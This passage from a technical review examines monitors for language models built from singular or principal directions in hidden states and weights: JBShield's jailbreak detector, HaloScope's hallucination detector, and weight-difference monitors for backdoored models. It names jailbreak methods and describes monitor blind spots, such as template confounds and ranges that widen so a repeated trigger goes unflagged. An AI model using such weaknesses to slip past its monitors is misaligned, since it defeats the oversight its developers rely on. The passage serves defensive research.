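Researchers still widely use the difference of means, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes, but later work has undermined the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model can't do. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work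 by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that found cones of directions, each able to control refusal.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, a finding *Minionese* also describes. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might catch these jailbreaks when one that reads the refusal direction could miss them.

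The difference of means can also contain unwanted differences between the two sets of prompts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that these can include topic, writing style and length if the data aren't balanced. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, so their directions may include some of these differences. The steering results show that the directions affect refusal, but they don't rule out a component due to style, which could cause false alarms in a monitor.

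### A few enormous coordinates

Some directions have large variance for reasons unrelated to a prompt's meaning. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that models give a few coordinates enormous values on certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The four values have magnitudes of about 2,600, 1,500, 800 and 480, compared with a median of 0.2. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages did no harm. The model depends on them as constants, so they reveal little about any particular input.

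Newer models have this problem too. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as pervasive and traces them to a single coordinate at the input of one feed-forward network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the affected hidden state points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and stays stable through later layers.

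A single very large activation can determine the top direction. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B adds almost 7 million to the squared length of its hidden state. As a rough estimate, if ordinary coordinates are around 0.5 in size, a hidden state with 4,096 of them has a squared length of about 1,000. One row with the largest value then contributes more squared length than 6,000 ordinary rows combined.

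Centring doesn't help much when only some rows have the large values. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 in 1% of the rows and zero in the rest. Subtracting its mean of 25 leaves a variance of about 62,000. If the other coordinates have a combined variance of 1,000, this one accounts for 98% of the total.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured shares like this in real models. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, even after centring. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

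A monitor that reads only the last token of each prompt also leaves out the first one, which probably avoids most of the problem in the Llama model. If the last token has a massive value in every row, centring removes the constant part, but the remaining variation can still be large. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, so its variance is about 20,000, which is 20 times the assumed total variance of the ordinary coordinates.

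Rescaling is more effective. The developer divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the SVD, which gives every coordinate a variance of one, so two massive coordinates out of 4,096 account for only 0.05% of the total variance. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) tested rescaling on GPT-2 and three other models of its generation, in which one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. After rescaling, similarities between words agreed better with human judgments.

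However, rescaling magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. The monitor must also apply the calibration set's rescaling to every new input. Another option is to scale every row to the same length, which stops a few long rows from dominating the rest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) normalises the difference within each pair before applying PCA.

Delisle and Tan instead removed the first component. They were training sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state from a small number of learned directions. In some models, only 4% to 39.5% of the 50 most important directions reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. With the first component removed, 73% to 99.5% reappeared in those models. For an SVD, removing the first component means ignoring v₁, because the other singular directions don't change. But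 removing it changes every calculation that depends on the total variance, including the usual rule for how many directions to keep.

### How many directions?

That rule keeps enough directions to reach a chosen share τ of the total squared singular values. Pan and colleagues call the resulting number the effective rank:

k = min { r : (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ }.

In the previous section's worked example, the first direction has 98.8% of the total and the first two together have 99.75%, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 95%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. Only the 99.9% threshold keeps the direction that revealed the unusual input.

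The same threshold can give very different numbers of components for different matrices. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of false answers, needed 97 to 184 components to reach 95% of the variance. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of refusals, the resulting shift had an effective rank of 1 in each of the first ten layers, and the rank peaked around layer 20.

If massive activations dominate the matrix, the directions kept can explain a high share of the variance and still leave out most of what the model uses. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, a small company study, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's hidden states onto their main directions and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly.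 Eight of the 768 directions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raised the perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which held 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145.

Another common rule is to plot the explained variance and stop at the "elbow", where further directions add little. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses ten directions on this basis. Like the effective rank, the elbow depends only on the singular values, which contain no information about harm. A developer with some labelled prompts can do better by trying several numbers of directions and keeping whichever number gives the best harm detection on held-out prompts.

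### Which layer and which token?

The developer also has to choose which layer and token position to take activations from. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and for every token that the chat format adds after the instruction. They chose the direction that best removed and induced refusal on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) chose the layer where safe and unsafe concepts are most separable.

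The middle layers are often a good place to start. In Im and Li's experiments, steering improved with depth up to about layer 13 and then got worse. Steering the residual stream tended to work better than steering at three other places within a layer. They got these results using the difference of means and then used layer 13 for all their methods, which may have put PCA at a slight disadvantage. The best layer for steering may also differ from the best layer for detection.

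When a developer tests many combinations of layer, token position and singular direction, a useless one can score well by chance. Suppose they test 32 layers, five token positions and ten directions, and none of the 1,600 candidates is related to harm, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5. On a test set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, each candidate's measured AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the candidates were independent, the best would typically score about 0.7. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the best score would be lower in practice. A larger test set also lowers it. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the best candidate would score only about 0.54.

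To avoid this, the developer can compute the directions on one set of prompts, choose the layer, token and number of directions on a second, and measure performance once on a third. Arditi and colleagues kept their evaluation prompts separate from the other two sets.

When data are scarce, the developer can instead use cross-validation, holding out a different part of the data in each round. *Detection Without Correction* used five rounds. In each, the principal components were computed from the training data only, and the classifier's settings were chosen by nested cross-validation, which repeats the procedure within the training data. The test prompts need to be excluded when computing the components, even though PCA and the SVD ignore labels, because directions computed partly from those prompts will fit them better than new ones.

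## How well do singular directions detect harmful and jailbreak prompts?

JBShield is a defence against jailbreaks that takes its directions from an SVD. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who developed it, argue that a model still represents the request inside a jailbreak as harmful, but complies because the wording around the request adds something else. They compute one direction for the harm, which they call the toxic concept, and another for what the wording adds, which they call the jailbreak concept. The detector flags a prompt only if it scores high on both.

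### Computing the two directions

The developer collects benign instructions, plainly harmful requests, and jailbreaks made with one attack method, with 30 prompts of each kind in most experiments. JBShield reads the last token's hidden state for each prompt, pairs each harmful prompt with a random benign one, and subtracts the benign state from the harmful one. It stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix, which it does not centre, and takes the top singular direction as the toxic direction. It finds the jailbreak direction the same way, using jailbreaks and plainly harmful prompts.

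Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ only in the concept of interest, but say such pairs are hard to construct from real prompts.

JBShield chooses a layer for each direction separately. For the toxic direction, it calculates the average cosine similarity between paired harmful and benign states at every layer and picks the layer with the lowest average, on the assumption that the two classes are furthest apart there. But with random pairs, a low similarity can also mean that prompts in general differ a lot from one another at that layer.

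### Scoring a new prompt

Let b be the average benign hidden state at the toxic layer and h the new prompt's hidden state. JBShield puts x = h − b into a matrix with a single row and computes that matrix's SVD. This sounds more elaborate than it is. A one-row matrix has only one non-zero singular value, the length of x, and the matching direction is x/‖x‖. The decomposition just rescales x to length one, so the toxic score is an ordinary cosine similarity:

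sₜ = vₜ · (h − b) / ‖h − b‖.

Dividing x by its length directly is also safer, because an SVD routine may return −x/‖x‖ and reverse the score's sign. The jailbreak score has the same form, with the average harmful state in place of b.

JBShield sets each threshold by maximising Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. A threshold that catches 27 of 30 harmful prompts and flags 3 of 30 benign ones has a J of 0.8, and so does one that catches 24 harmful prompts and flags no benign ones. The second threshold would be far better on real traffic, where nearly all prompts are harmless.

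Thirty benign prompts are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A detector that flags 10% of benign prompts still has about a 4% chance of flagging none of the 30. The thresholds also come from the same prompts as the directions, so they probably separate these prompts better than they would new ones. The jailbreak threshold comes only from harmful prompts and jailbreaks, so the calibration doesn't ensure that benign prompts fall below it.

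### Accuracy on nine attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They used 850 benign prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 850 harmful ones from two standard benchmarks. Nine attack methods produced 32,600 jailbreaks. JBShield's average accuracy was 95%. Averaged over the nine attacks, accuracy ranged from about 90% on Llama-2 7B to 99% on Vicuna-13B. The average F1 score was 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks.

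Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, had an average accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 of 0.75. The accuracy gap is probably misleading, because the baselines' accuracy figures most likely count only jailbreak prompts. Several other baselines have an accuracy of 0.00, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.50 on a balanced test set. F1 is a fairer comparison because, for a detector with few false alarms, it is nearly the same whether or not non-jailbreak prompts are counted.

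Many of the test jailbreaks also didn't work. None of the 50 Zulu translations tried on Vicuna-13B got a harmful answer, yet JBShield's 99% accuracy on that attack counts detections of such prompts. A harder test used 100 jailbreaks from the internet that had worked on all five models. JBShield was calibrated on 30 of them and tested on the other 70, and its accuracy was between 79% and 88%.

JBShield can also change the hidden states when it flags a prompt. It adds a multiple of the toxic direction and subtracts a multiple of the jailbreak direction, which lowered the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 2%. Making only one of these changes lowered it to 12% or 13%, so the directions do affect what the models do.

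### How many calibration prompts?

The researchers varied the number of calibration prompts per group on Mistral-7B. These are the F1 scores:

| Attack | How it disguises the request | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild | Users write prompts and share them online | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GCG | Adds an optimised string of tokens | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
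| SAA | Combines a template with an optimised ending | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a role-play template | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| PAIR | Has a second language model refine the prompt | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request and reassembles it | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Puzzler | Gives indirect clues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
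| Zulu | Translates the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | Encodes the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

PAIR is the extreme case, with F1 rising from 0.18 at 10 prompts to 0.86 at 30. The published accuracies make it possible to work out what changed. If a test set has equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, and t and f are the true and false positive rates, then

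accuracy = (1 + t − f)/2 and F1 = 2t/(1 + t + f).

With 10 calibration prompts, accuracy on PAIR was 0.55, which implies that JBShield caught about 10% of the jailbreaks and flagged almost no ordinary instructions. With 30, accuracy was 0.84, which implies that it caught about 98% of the jailbreaks but also flagged about 30% of ordinary instructions (about 22% to 33%, allowing for rounding). JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the toxic direction alone must have flagged at least as many ordinary instructions.

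These are estimates because some of the paper's figures don't fit a balanced test set. For example, the paper reports an accuracy of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.75 for Puzzler on Vicuna-13B.

More calibration prompts made detection worse for in-the-wild prompts and DrAttack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is odd because more data usually reduces overfitting. By the same calculation, the false positive rate for in-the-wild prompts rose from roughly 10% with 10 calibration prompts to more than 30% with 50. The drop for Puzzler means little because each model has only 50 Puzzler prompts, so calibrating on 50 leaves none for a proper test.

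### One jailbreak direction per attack

JBShield computes a separate jailbreak direction, layer and threshold for each type of attack. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, point out that this assumes the defender knows which type of attack is coming. In practice the defender doesn't know this, and some attacks will be new ones invented after the developer calibrated the monitor.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a direction from one attack could detect the others on Mistral-7B. In most combinations, accuracy was above 0.84 and F1 was above 0.86. AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64 were easy to detect whichever attack the direction came from. Puzzler was the exception, with F1 below 0.2, which the researchers think may be due to more false alarms.

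Alternatively, the developer can run the detector with all nine jailbreak directions and raise an alarm if any of them fires together with the toxic direction. Each extra direction adds chances for a false alarm, but if all nine share one toxic direction and threshold, the combined false positive rate can't exceed the rate for the toxic direction alone. The toxic direction is then the main protection against false alarms, so it matters whether it really responds to harm.

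### What does the toxic direction respond to?

One test used 850 AutoDAN jailbreaks in which a benign request replaced the harmful one. The prompts kept their role-play template, so the jailbreak direction should fire on them but the toxic direction shouldn't. The toxic direction fired on only 3% of the prompts in Llama-2 7B, 7% in Llama-3 8B and 9% in Vicuna-7B, but on 81% in both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B.

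In those two models, the toxic direction seems to react to the template as much as to the request. The main results wouldn't show this, because the benign prompts there are plain instructions without templates. A detector that only recognised long role-play templates would also do well against AutoDAN in that test, but in use it would flag harmless role-play prompts.

Harmless prompts with alarming words cause fewer false positives. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, JBShield flagged 6% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Vicuna-7B and none on the other three models. Mistral's rate is surprisingly far below the roughly 30% implied for ordinary instructions with the PAIR calibration. The OR-Bench test may have used a jailbreak direction calibrated on a different attack, which could explain the gap.

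JBShield also provides a way to put words to its directions. It multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. For layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the lists include:

| Prompts compared | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Harmful and benign | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical |
| PAIR and harmful | yes, sure, Sure, Subject |
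| AutoDAN and harmful | character, protagon, persona, imagined |
| Base64 and harmful | decode, interpretation, received, reception |
| GCG and harmful | CHANT, Subject, plaat, bekan |
| Puzzler and harmful | bekan, occas, CHANT, plaat |

The first four lists fit the theory well. The last two, for GCG and Puzzler, give no information about those attacks, and they share three of their four fragments even though the attacks work in completely different ways. The researchers removed unreadable characters before making the lists.

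Some readable token lists also don't match the concept their direction should represent. Comparing SAA jailbreaks with benign prompts should give a toxic direction, but the direction's top tokens in Mistral-7B are "sure", "Sure", "sorry" and "assured", most of which suggest compliance. In Llama-3 8B, the top tokens of the jailbreak direction for in-the-wild prompts are a full stop, a colon and the letters S and C. JBShield still detected those prompts with 91% accuracy, so a direction can be useful for detection even if its token list is meaningless.

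### Detectors that use other directions

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) compares JBShield with FrameShield, a detector that relies on how a prompt frames its request rather than what it asks for. It tests both on the same jailbreaks, which come from the research group that developed PAIR. JBShield's accuracy was 83%, 83% and 87% on three Qwen models, well below the 95% average in JBShield's own paper but close to that paper's average of 87% for PAIR. *Hiding in Plain Text* presents FrameShield as an improvement, although JBShield had the highest accuracy on one of the three Qwen models. Because FrameShield depends only on framing, it can also detect jailbreaks whose harmful goals were absent from the calibration data.

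Another approach is to combine scores from many parts of a model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues computed as a difference of means. The method projects the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, onto this direction and standardises the scores using benign prompts. It keeps the components whose scores for harmful and benign prompts overlap little, then averages the highest scores.

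This analysis supports JBShield's starting point. Successful jailbreaks strongly reduced the refusal signal in about 20 attention heads, mostly in the first few layers, but a similar number of heads, mostly in the middle layers, responded even more strongly to these jailbreaks than to plain harmful requests. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads in Llama-3 8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 0% to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%.

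On ten benchmarks of harmful prompts, the detector had an average macro-F1 of 0.888 with Llama-3 8B, while dedicated text classifiers scored between 0.599 and 0.880. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes. With Llama-2 7B, the detector scored 0.752, so its performance depends a lot on the model.

Yin and colleagues also tested their detector on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, using Llama-3 8B. It flagged 58% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0% for JBShield. JBShield is designed to detect jailbreaks, and these prompts contain none, so its second condition can prevent an alarm even when the toxic score is high. The 0% rate therefore doesn't show that JBShield's toxic direction is better at recognising harmless requests. JBShield also doesn't flag harmful requests without a jailbreak, so it relies on the model to refuse them.

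Trained probes need many more labels. Oldfield and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 labelled training prompts, many of them adversarial. The bilinear probe multiplies pairs of coordinates, and the polynomial probe includes products of up to five. The F1 scores on the test set, in percent, were:

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
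|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Small neural network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The extra complexity adds at most about 1.5 points, which suggests that a single well-chosen direction captures most of what these probes can find. The choice of test prompts matters much more. All the probes scored at least 95% on validation prompts held out from the training data, but 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set. JBShield's calibration and test prompts come from the same collections, so its scores resemble the validation scores more than the test scores.

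Yin and colleagues' detector had a macro-F1 between 0.78 and 0.82 on the WildGuard test prompts, one of their ten benchmarks. The models and the exact metric differ, but tens of thousands of labels seem to add a few points. Ermellino and colleagues also found that one direction at one layer was enough to separate safe from unsafe text. Their linear classifier worked in areas as different as law, finance and computer code, and in 16 languages besides English.

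### What does the decomposition add?

An SVD provides a ranked set of singular directions, but JBShield uses only the first from each matrix. Using an SVD is therefore justified only if these directions are better than a difference of means.

In theory, variance in the differences can tilt the top singular direction away from the difference of means, as the previous section showed.

Random pairing makes this worse. Take two harmful prompts at (3, 2) and (−3, 2), and two benign ones at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The classes differ only along the second axis. There are two ways to pair them:

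| Pairing | Differences | Top singular direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first coordinate | (0, 2) and (0, 2) | Second axis | (0, 2) |
| Opposite first coordinates | (6, 2) and (−6, 2) | First axis | (0, 2) |

The same four prompts produce a perfect detector under the first pairing and a useless one under the second, even though the difference of means doesn't change. The effect should be smaller with 30 pairs, but a developer who pairs the same prompts differently can still get a different singular direction.

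Zhang and colleagues test what their directions contribute only indirectly, by comparing JBShield with a simpler detector that measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden state and the average state of each class. The simpler detector's F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for JBShield. However, JBShield also subtracts a class average before taking the cosine, and that step alone could explain much of the gap.

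Suppose the benign average is (10, 0) and the harmful average is (10, 2). A new prompt at (10, 1.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the benign average and more than 0.99 with the harmful one, because all three share a large first coordinate. Subtracting the benign average from the prompt leaves (0, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the difference between the two averages. A fairer test would replace JBShield's singular directions with differences of means and keep everything else the same.

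JBShield's advantage over a trained probe is that it needs only 90 labelled prompts per attack. A difference of means can use the same 90. Neither method can account for how much each class varies along different directions, but a probe can learn this from enough examples.

### Attackers who know the detector

In JBShield's own tests, attackers who took the defence into account had average success rates of 4% or less. Derya and Sunar have since shown that an attacker who knows how the detector works can defeat it at a substantial rate. JBShield's 95% average accuracy therefore applies only to attackers who aren't trying to evade it.

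Derya and Sunar propose a different detector that measures cosine similarity to the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 numbers per prompt, and the detector uses a Mahalanobis distance to check whether their combination is unusual. Developers can calibrate it using only harmless and harmful prompts, without jailbreak examples. In their tests, the best attack designed with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time.

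## Can the directions be found without labelled examples of the danger?

JBShield can't compute a direction for an attack without examples of it, and a defender has no examples of a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows. Since the SVD needs no labels, developers could in principle decompose whatever data they have and monitor the resulting directions. Researchers have tried this with the hidden states of a model's own answers and with the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Decomposing the weight changes has given more convincing results, but it only works for dangers that fine-tuning introduced.

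### Sorting a model's own answers

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, applied the idea to hallucinations, which are false or made-up answers that a model presents as true. A deployed model produces a large supply of answers, some true and some false, without anyone labelling them. HaloScope turns this mixture into a detector in five steps:

1. Run each question and its answer through the model, and record the hidden state of the last token.
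2. Subtract the average hidden state, and compute the SVD of the resulting matrix.
3. Score each answer by its projections onto the first k singular directions.
4. Provisionally label the answers that score above a threshold as false and the rest as true.
5. Train a small neural network on these provisional labels, and use it as the detector.

If fᵢ is the centred hidden state of answer i, the score in step 3 is

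ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (fᵢ · vⱼ)²,

where j runs from 1 to k. The factor σⱼ gives the most weight to the directions along which answers vary most, which is the opposite of what standardised scores do. In the earlier three-coordinate example, v₁ would supply 99.6% of ζ and v₃ only 0.2%, although v₃ supplied 81% of the squared Mahalanobis distance. HaloScope can therefore only work if false answers differ from true ones along the strongest directions.

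When k is 1, the score ranks answers by their squared projection onto v₁. Tran, Li and Madry had already used this quantity in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) to clean poisoned training data for image classifiers. An attacker adds falsely labelled images that contain a hidden trigger. The defender decomposes the network's centred internal representations of all the images with a given label, removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. This works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the others with the same label.

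Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on Llama 2 and OPT models, which date from 2022 and 2023. They kept a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and treated the rest as unlabelled. An answer counted as true if a learned similarity measure gave it more than 0.5 against a reference answer. The table gives AUROC for HaloScope and for the best of ten rival methods on each dataset:

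| Dataset | Questions | Llama 2 7B: HaloScope | Best rival | OPT 6.7B: HaloScope | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.732 | 0.639 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 9,960 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.715 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 7,983 | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.712 |
| TyDiQA-GP (reading comprehension) | 3,696 | 0.940 | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.753 |

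The best competing method on TruthfulQA was a version of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which also needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. On the same dataset, a classifier trained with correct labels for every answer reached 0.810 with Llama 2 7B, so using provisional labels instead lowered the score by only about two points.

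The TruthfulQA test set has only about 200 questions, so an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. HaloScope scored 0.755 with 500 unlabelled answers and 0.786 with 512. Twelve extra answers can't plausibly explain that gain, so differences of this size are probably noise. HaloScope's lead of 0.106 over CCS is too large to dismiss as noise.

Du and colleagues varied the number of directions, k, from 1 to 10 on TruthfulQA and found that a moderate number worked best. Leaving out the singular-value weights lowered the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.772 on TruthfulQA and from 0.940 to 0.903 on TyDiQA-GP. Layers 8 to 14 gave the best results. Using ζ directly, without the neural network, gave worse results on all four datasets. The directions transferred fairly well between datasets. Directions computed from TriviaQA answers gave an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA after the researchers trained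 the classifier on provisional labels for the TruthfulQA answers.

HaloScope still uses some labels, because the researchers chose the layer, k and the threshold using the 100 validation questions, which had reference answers. That is about as many labelled examples as JBShield needs per attack. Comparing HaloScope with a difference of means computed from those 100 answers would show how much the unlabelled answers add.

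### When do false answers stand out?

Du and colleagues assume that most answers are true and that false ones lie farther from the centre. Suppose a share π of the answers is false, and the average false answer lies a distance δ from the average true one along a direction w. After centring, true answers average −πδ along w and false ones average (1−π)δ, so the false average is farther from the centre only if fewer than half the answers are false. The gap between the classes adds π(1−π)δ² to the variance along w, and w becomes the top direction only if the total variance along it is then larger than along any other direction.

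Suppose δ is 10 and each class has a variance of 1 along w. A direction perpendicular to w reflects the topic of the question and has a variance of 9.

| Share of false answers | Total variance along w | Top direction | Squared average of true answers along w | Squared average of false answers along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99 | Topic | 0.01 | 98 |
| 20% | 17 | w | 4 | 64 |
| 50% | 26 | w | 25 | 25 |
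| 80% | 17 | w | 64 | 4 |

HaloScope's score works well when 20% of the answers are false. At 50%, the SVD finds w most easily, but the squared score doesn't separate the classes because they lie equally far from the centre. At 80%, true answers get the higher scores, so the provisional labels are mostly wrong. A weak model could easily give that many false answers to hard questions. The scores wouldn't reverse if false answers were more scattered than true ones instead of displaced in one direction.

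At 1%, false answers are extreme along w, but the top direction represents the topic. Scoring with two directions solves the problem here, because the average false answer then scores about six times as high as the average true one. This may be why more than one direction helped in the experiments. But in a real model, dozens of directions unrelated to truth could rank above w, and including them all in the score would add their noise.

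### HaloScope in a later benchmark

HaloScope did much worse when Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared it with other detectors on newer models and 17 datasets, which range from trivia to computer code. These are some of the average AUROC values:

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| CCS | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
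| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained with labels | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The perplexity of the model's own answer, which requires neither labels nor hidden states, beat HaloScope on all four models. Nine of HaloScope's 17 results are identical to two decimals of a percentage point for the two Llama models. Such a match is very unlikely between different models, so some of the Llama figures may be errors. But HaloScope did no better on the Qwen models.

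The benchmark's version of HaloScope uses labels to make three choices, so it doesn't test whether the method works without them. It chooses the number of components (up to 15), whether high or low scores indicate a false answer, and the threshold for the provisional labels, each time keeping the option with the best AUROC on labelled training answers. Using labels to decide whether high or low scores indicate a false answer should also protect this version from the reversal that occurs when most answers are false.

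Other changes probably put HaloScope at a disadvantage. The benchmark's version uses the final layer by default, whereas Du and colleagues got their best results from middle layers. It also averages the hidden states over the answer instead of using the last token's hidden state, omits the singular-value weights, and replaces the neural network with logistic regression.

The choice of layer can't fully explain the low scores, because SAPLMA also reads the final layer by default and its averages were 0.73 to 0.78. A classifier with correct labels could therefore find information about truth there, but distance along the top directions predicted truth poorly. The low scores suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings, which a developer without labels would have no way to choose, but they don't refute the original results.

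### Directions from a change in the weights

A backdoor trigger may occur in one prompt in a million, so it contributes almost nothing to the variance of ordinary hidden states. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, demonstrated the problem on a model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They ran PCA on the hidden states of 626 prompts without the trigger and some harmful prompts with it. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but failed when there were 10. Between these two cases, π in the formula above falls from 33% to 1.6%, which makes the variance due to the trigger about 14 times smaller.

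They also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which PCA's F1 for detecting concepts fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when only 1% of the examples were positive. This is weaker evidence because F1 falls when positives are rare, even if the direction stays the same. A detector that catches 70% of positives and flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 at 1%.

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the problem by decomposing weights, which requires no examples of the trigger. Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feed-forward network. For each of them, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and computes the SVD of the difference:

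ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

When a vector a enters the matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ.

The monitor uses the vectors uᵢ instead of the vᵢ because the uᵢ lie in the same space as the hidden states. The uᵢ are the right singular vectors of the transposed matrix. Suppose σ₁ is 5. Then an ordinary input with v₁ · a = 0.1 moves the output by 0.5 along u₁, while a triggered input with v₁ · a = 2 moves it by 10.

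If fine-tuning taught the model to respond strongly to a trigger, that response should appear among the larger terms of the sum. This must happen when gradient descent trains the matrix on a single fixed input vector, because the total change then has only one non-zero singular value, however many steps the training takes. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so this simple case is a reason to expect the method to work for a backdoor, but not a guarantee.

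The monitor keeps the top 20 directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and computes their cosine similarity with the hidden state of every token. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. It flags an input if any token's value falls more than 0.01 outside its range.

After an alarm, the monitor widens the range to include the new value. A second use of the same trigger might then raise no alarm, so the detection rates below apply to the first use. An operator would have to investigate the first alarm or stop the range from widening.

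The false positive rate is at most about 2t/n for a monitor that tracks t directions and has already processed n − 1 normal inputs. If the next input comes from the same distribution, it has a 1/n chance of giving the highest value so far along a given direction and a 1/n chance of giving the lowest. The chance of a false positive is at most the sum of these chances over all t directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations to simulate normal traffic for the backdoor tests, setting the ranges on the first 90% and measuring false positives on the rest. They also left out the last three layers. For a 32-layer model, that leaves 1,160 directions and bounds the false positive rate at about 5%, or 10% with the separate ranges for user and model. The measured rates were much lower, perhaps because the same unusual inputs tend to fall outside several ranges at once.

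### Backdoors and forgotten topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors and on models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. On the unlearned models, the monitor should flag questions about the removed topic. LoRA, in the first column, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by restricting the weight change to a few directions.

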